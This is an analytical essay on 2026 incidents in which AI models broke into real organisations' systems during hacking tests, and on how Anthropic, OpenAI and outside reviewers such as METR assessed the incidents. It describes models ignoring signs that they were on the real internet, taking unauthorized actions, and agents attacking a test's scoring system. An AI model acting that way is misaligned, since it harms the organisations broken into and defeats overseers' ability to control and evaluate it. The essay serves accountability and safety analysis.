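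Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning the setup was more to blame than the models' behavior. The company was cautiously optimistic, partly because its newest model had stopped attacking once it identified its target as real.

Anthropic changed its mind in September, after a closer study showed that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The company admitted that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. When researchers reran the newest model from different points in the same incident, it usually continued the attack, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic had been reassured by a single good outcome, as NASA was when a shuttle with a damaged seal came back safely.

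The first search had also missed a fourth break-in, from January 2026, which Anthropic did not discover until August. The company had described milder forms of this behavior in earlier model reports, but its checks before release had not shown that it could become this serious. Anthropic had never run a hacking test that combined mixed signals about whether the setting was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

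Anthropic attributed its first interpretation to the wish to disclose the incidents quickly. That is plausible, but this interpretation also made its models look better, so the company's interest in a favorable answer may have influenced it too. The later correction is evidence against a lasting bias, because the company published it voluntarily and it made the models look worse.

Other developers had similar problems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Meta's models had also hacked real systems during testing, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions after the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave it internet access.

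A shared assumption is a more likely explanation for failures at several companies than one company's culture. In its July post, Anthropic acknowledged that a hacking test containing only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk", since nothing inside it is real. That reasoning depends on the model staying inside the test, which becomes less certain as models get better at hacking.

### Disclosures and delays

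Companies that cared only about their reputations would have kept some of this quiet. The two affected organizations that Anthropic initially managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins, so Anthropic might have avoided exposure by saying nothing. OpenAI could not stay silent as easily because Hugging Face had already announced the attack, but OpenAI identified itself within two days of the alert that led to the discovery. It also published many details that California could use against it.

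However, developers who are open about past mistakes can still misjudge the next risk. In its July report, Anthropic described the break-ins candidly but judged the models too favorably.

A costly delay is better evidence that a company takes a danger seriously. By late August, OpenAI had paused some training and put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. At NASA, by contrast, major safety improvements usually followed an accident.

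The six-week delay may do little to slow the arrival of dangerous AI. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, only 5 to 7 percent of its length. Anthropic is also continuing its smaller-scale research, which reduces how much the delay sets it back.

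The forecast does not measure whether the extra work will make the next model safer. Six weeks of better security could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive at almost the same time. The delay is therefore good evidence that Anthropic will accept some commercial cost for safety, but it does little to show that the company's estimate of the remaining risk is accurate.

### Who makes a second estimate

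Correcting a sincere but biased estimate requires a second estimate from someone with less at stake. California, the European Union and Anthropic's own policy each provide some outside check, but most of these checks apply to the company's estimate and don't produce a second one.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. The largest developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. An executive who privately believed that a risk was 1 in 100 could not safely announce that it was 1 in 100,000, but one who sincerely believed the lower figure would have a defense if the belief was reasonable. A court would struggle to call a low estimate unreasonable without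 a record of past failures like the one that existed for rockets.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary code that companies can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI law. Its safety chapter calls for a "healthy risk culture", in which leaders make clear that safety matters, staff can challenge decisions, and people who assess risks have enough independence and suitable incentives. These provisions address problems that the Rogers Commission and Vaughan found at NASA. They aim to make the first risk estimate less biased, although the company still makes that estimate itself.

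The code also calls for qualified outside evaluators to test models that pose the most serious risks, with some exceptions. They can provide independent evidence for a second estimate, but the company decides what to conclude from it. The EU law's reporting rules may not apply to the unreleased model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

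A company can comply with safety rules and still leave risks too high. METR (2025) published a template for a company safety framework, based mainly on the EU code and to a lesser extent on other sources, including SB 53. METR warned that it did not believe the template would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

Independent review of a company's risk report comes closest to producing a second estimate. Anthropic's policy requires such a review in certain circumstances, by experts who have no major conflicts of interest and can see all or nearly all of the report. When the policy took effect in February 2026, none of the company's models required a review, though it was running pilots. METR's review of the assessment for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that outsiders can publish their own conclusion. METR also found that the risk was very low. But a reviewer who only checks the company's reasoning may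 adopt its assumptions, including its list of credible dangers. To produce a second estimate, the reviewer has to look for dangers the company left out and judge the total risk separately.

Outside researchers added an important finding to OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, worked at OpenAI for six days and examined about 1,300 transcripts, relying heavily on AI tools because there was so much material. OpenAI's account emphasized agents looking for solutions to their tasks, but the researchers concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored. This matters for prevention because hiding the answers would not stop agents from attacking the scoring system.

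OpenAI set the period the investigators would study and could remove non-public information from the published version. Its own investigation and planned repairs were outside the investigators' scope, so they did not determine why staff had allowed the tests to continue. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It stood by its conclusions but disclosed that some judgment calls about drafting and redaction were affected by its wish to maintain good relationships with AI companies and avoid discouraging them from inviting outsiders in future.

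The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has called for companies to log such incidents systematically and for independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's findings. A standing requirement for such investigations would help because investigators would no longer need the company's invitation. They would also need access to the staff and records behind decisions such as the one on 27 June, because transcripts of the agents' behavior cannot show why people let a test continue.
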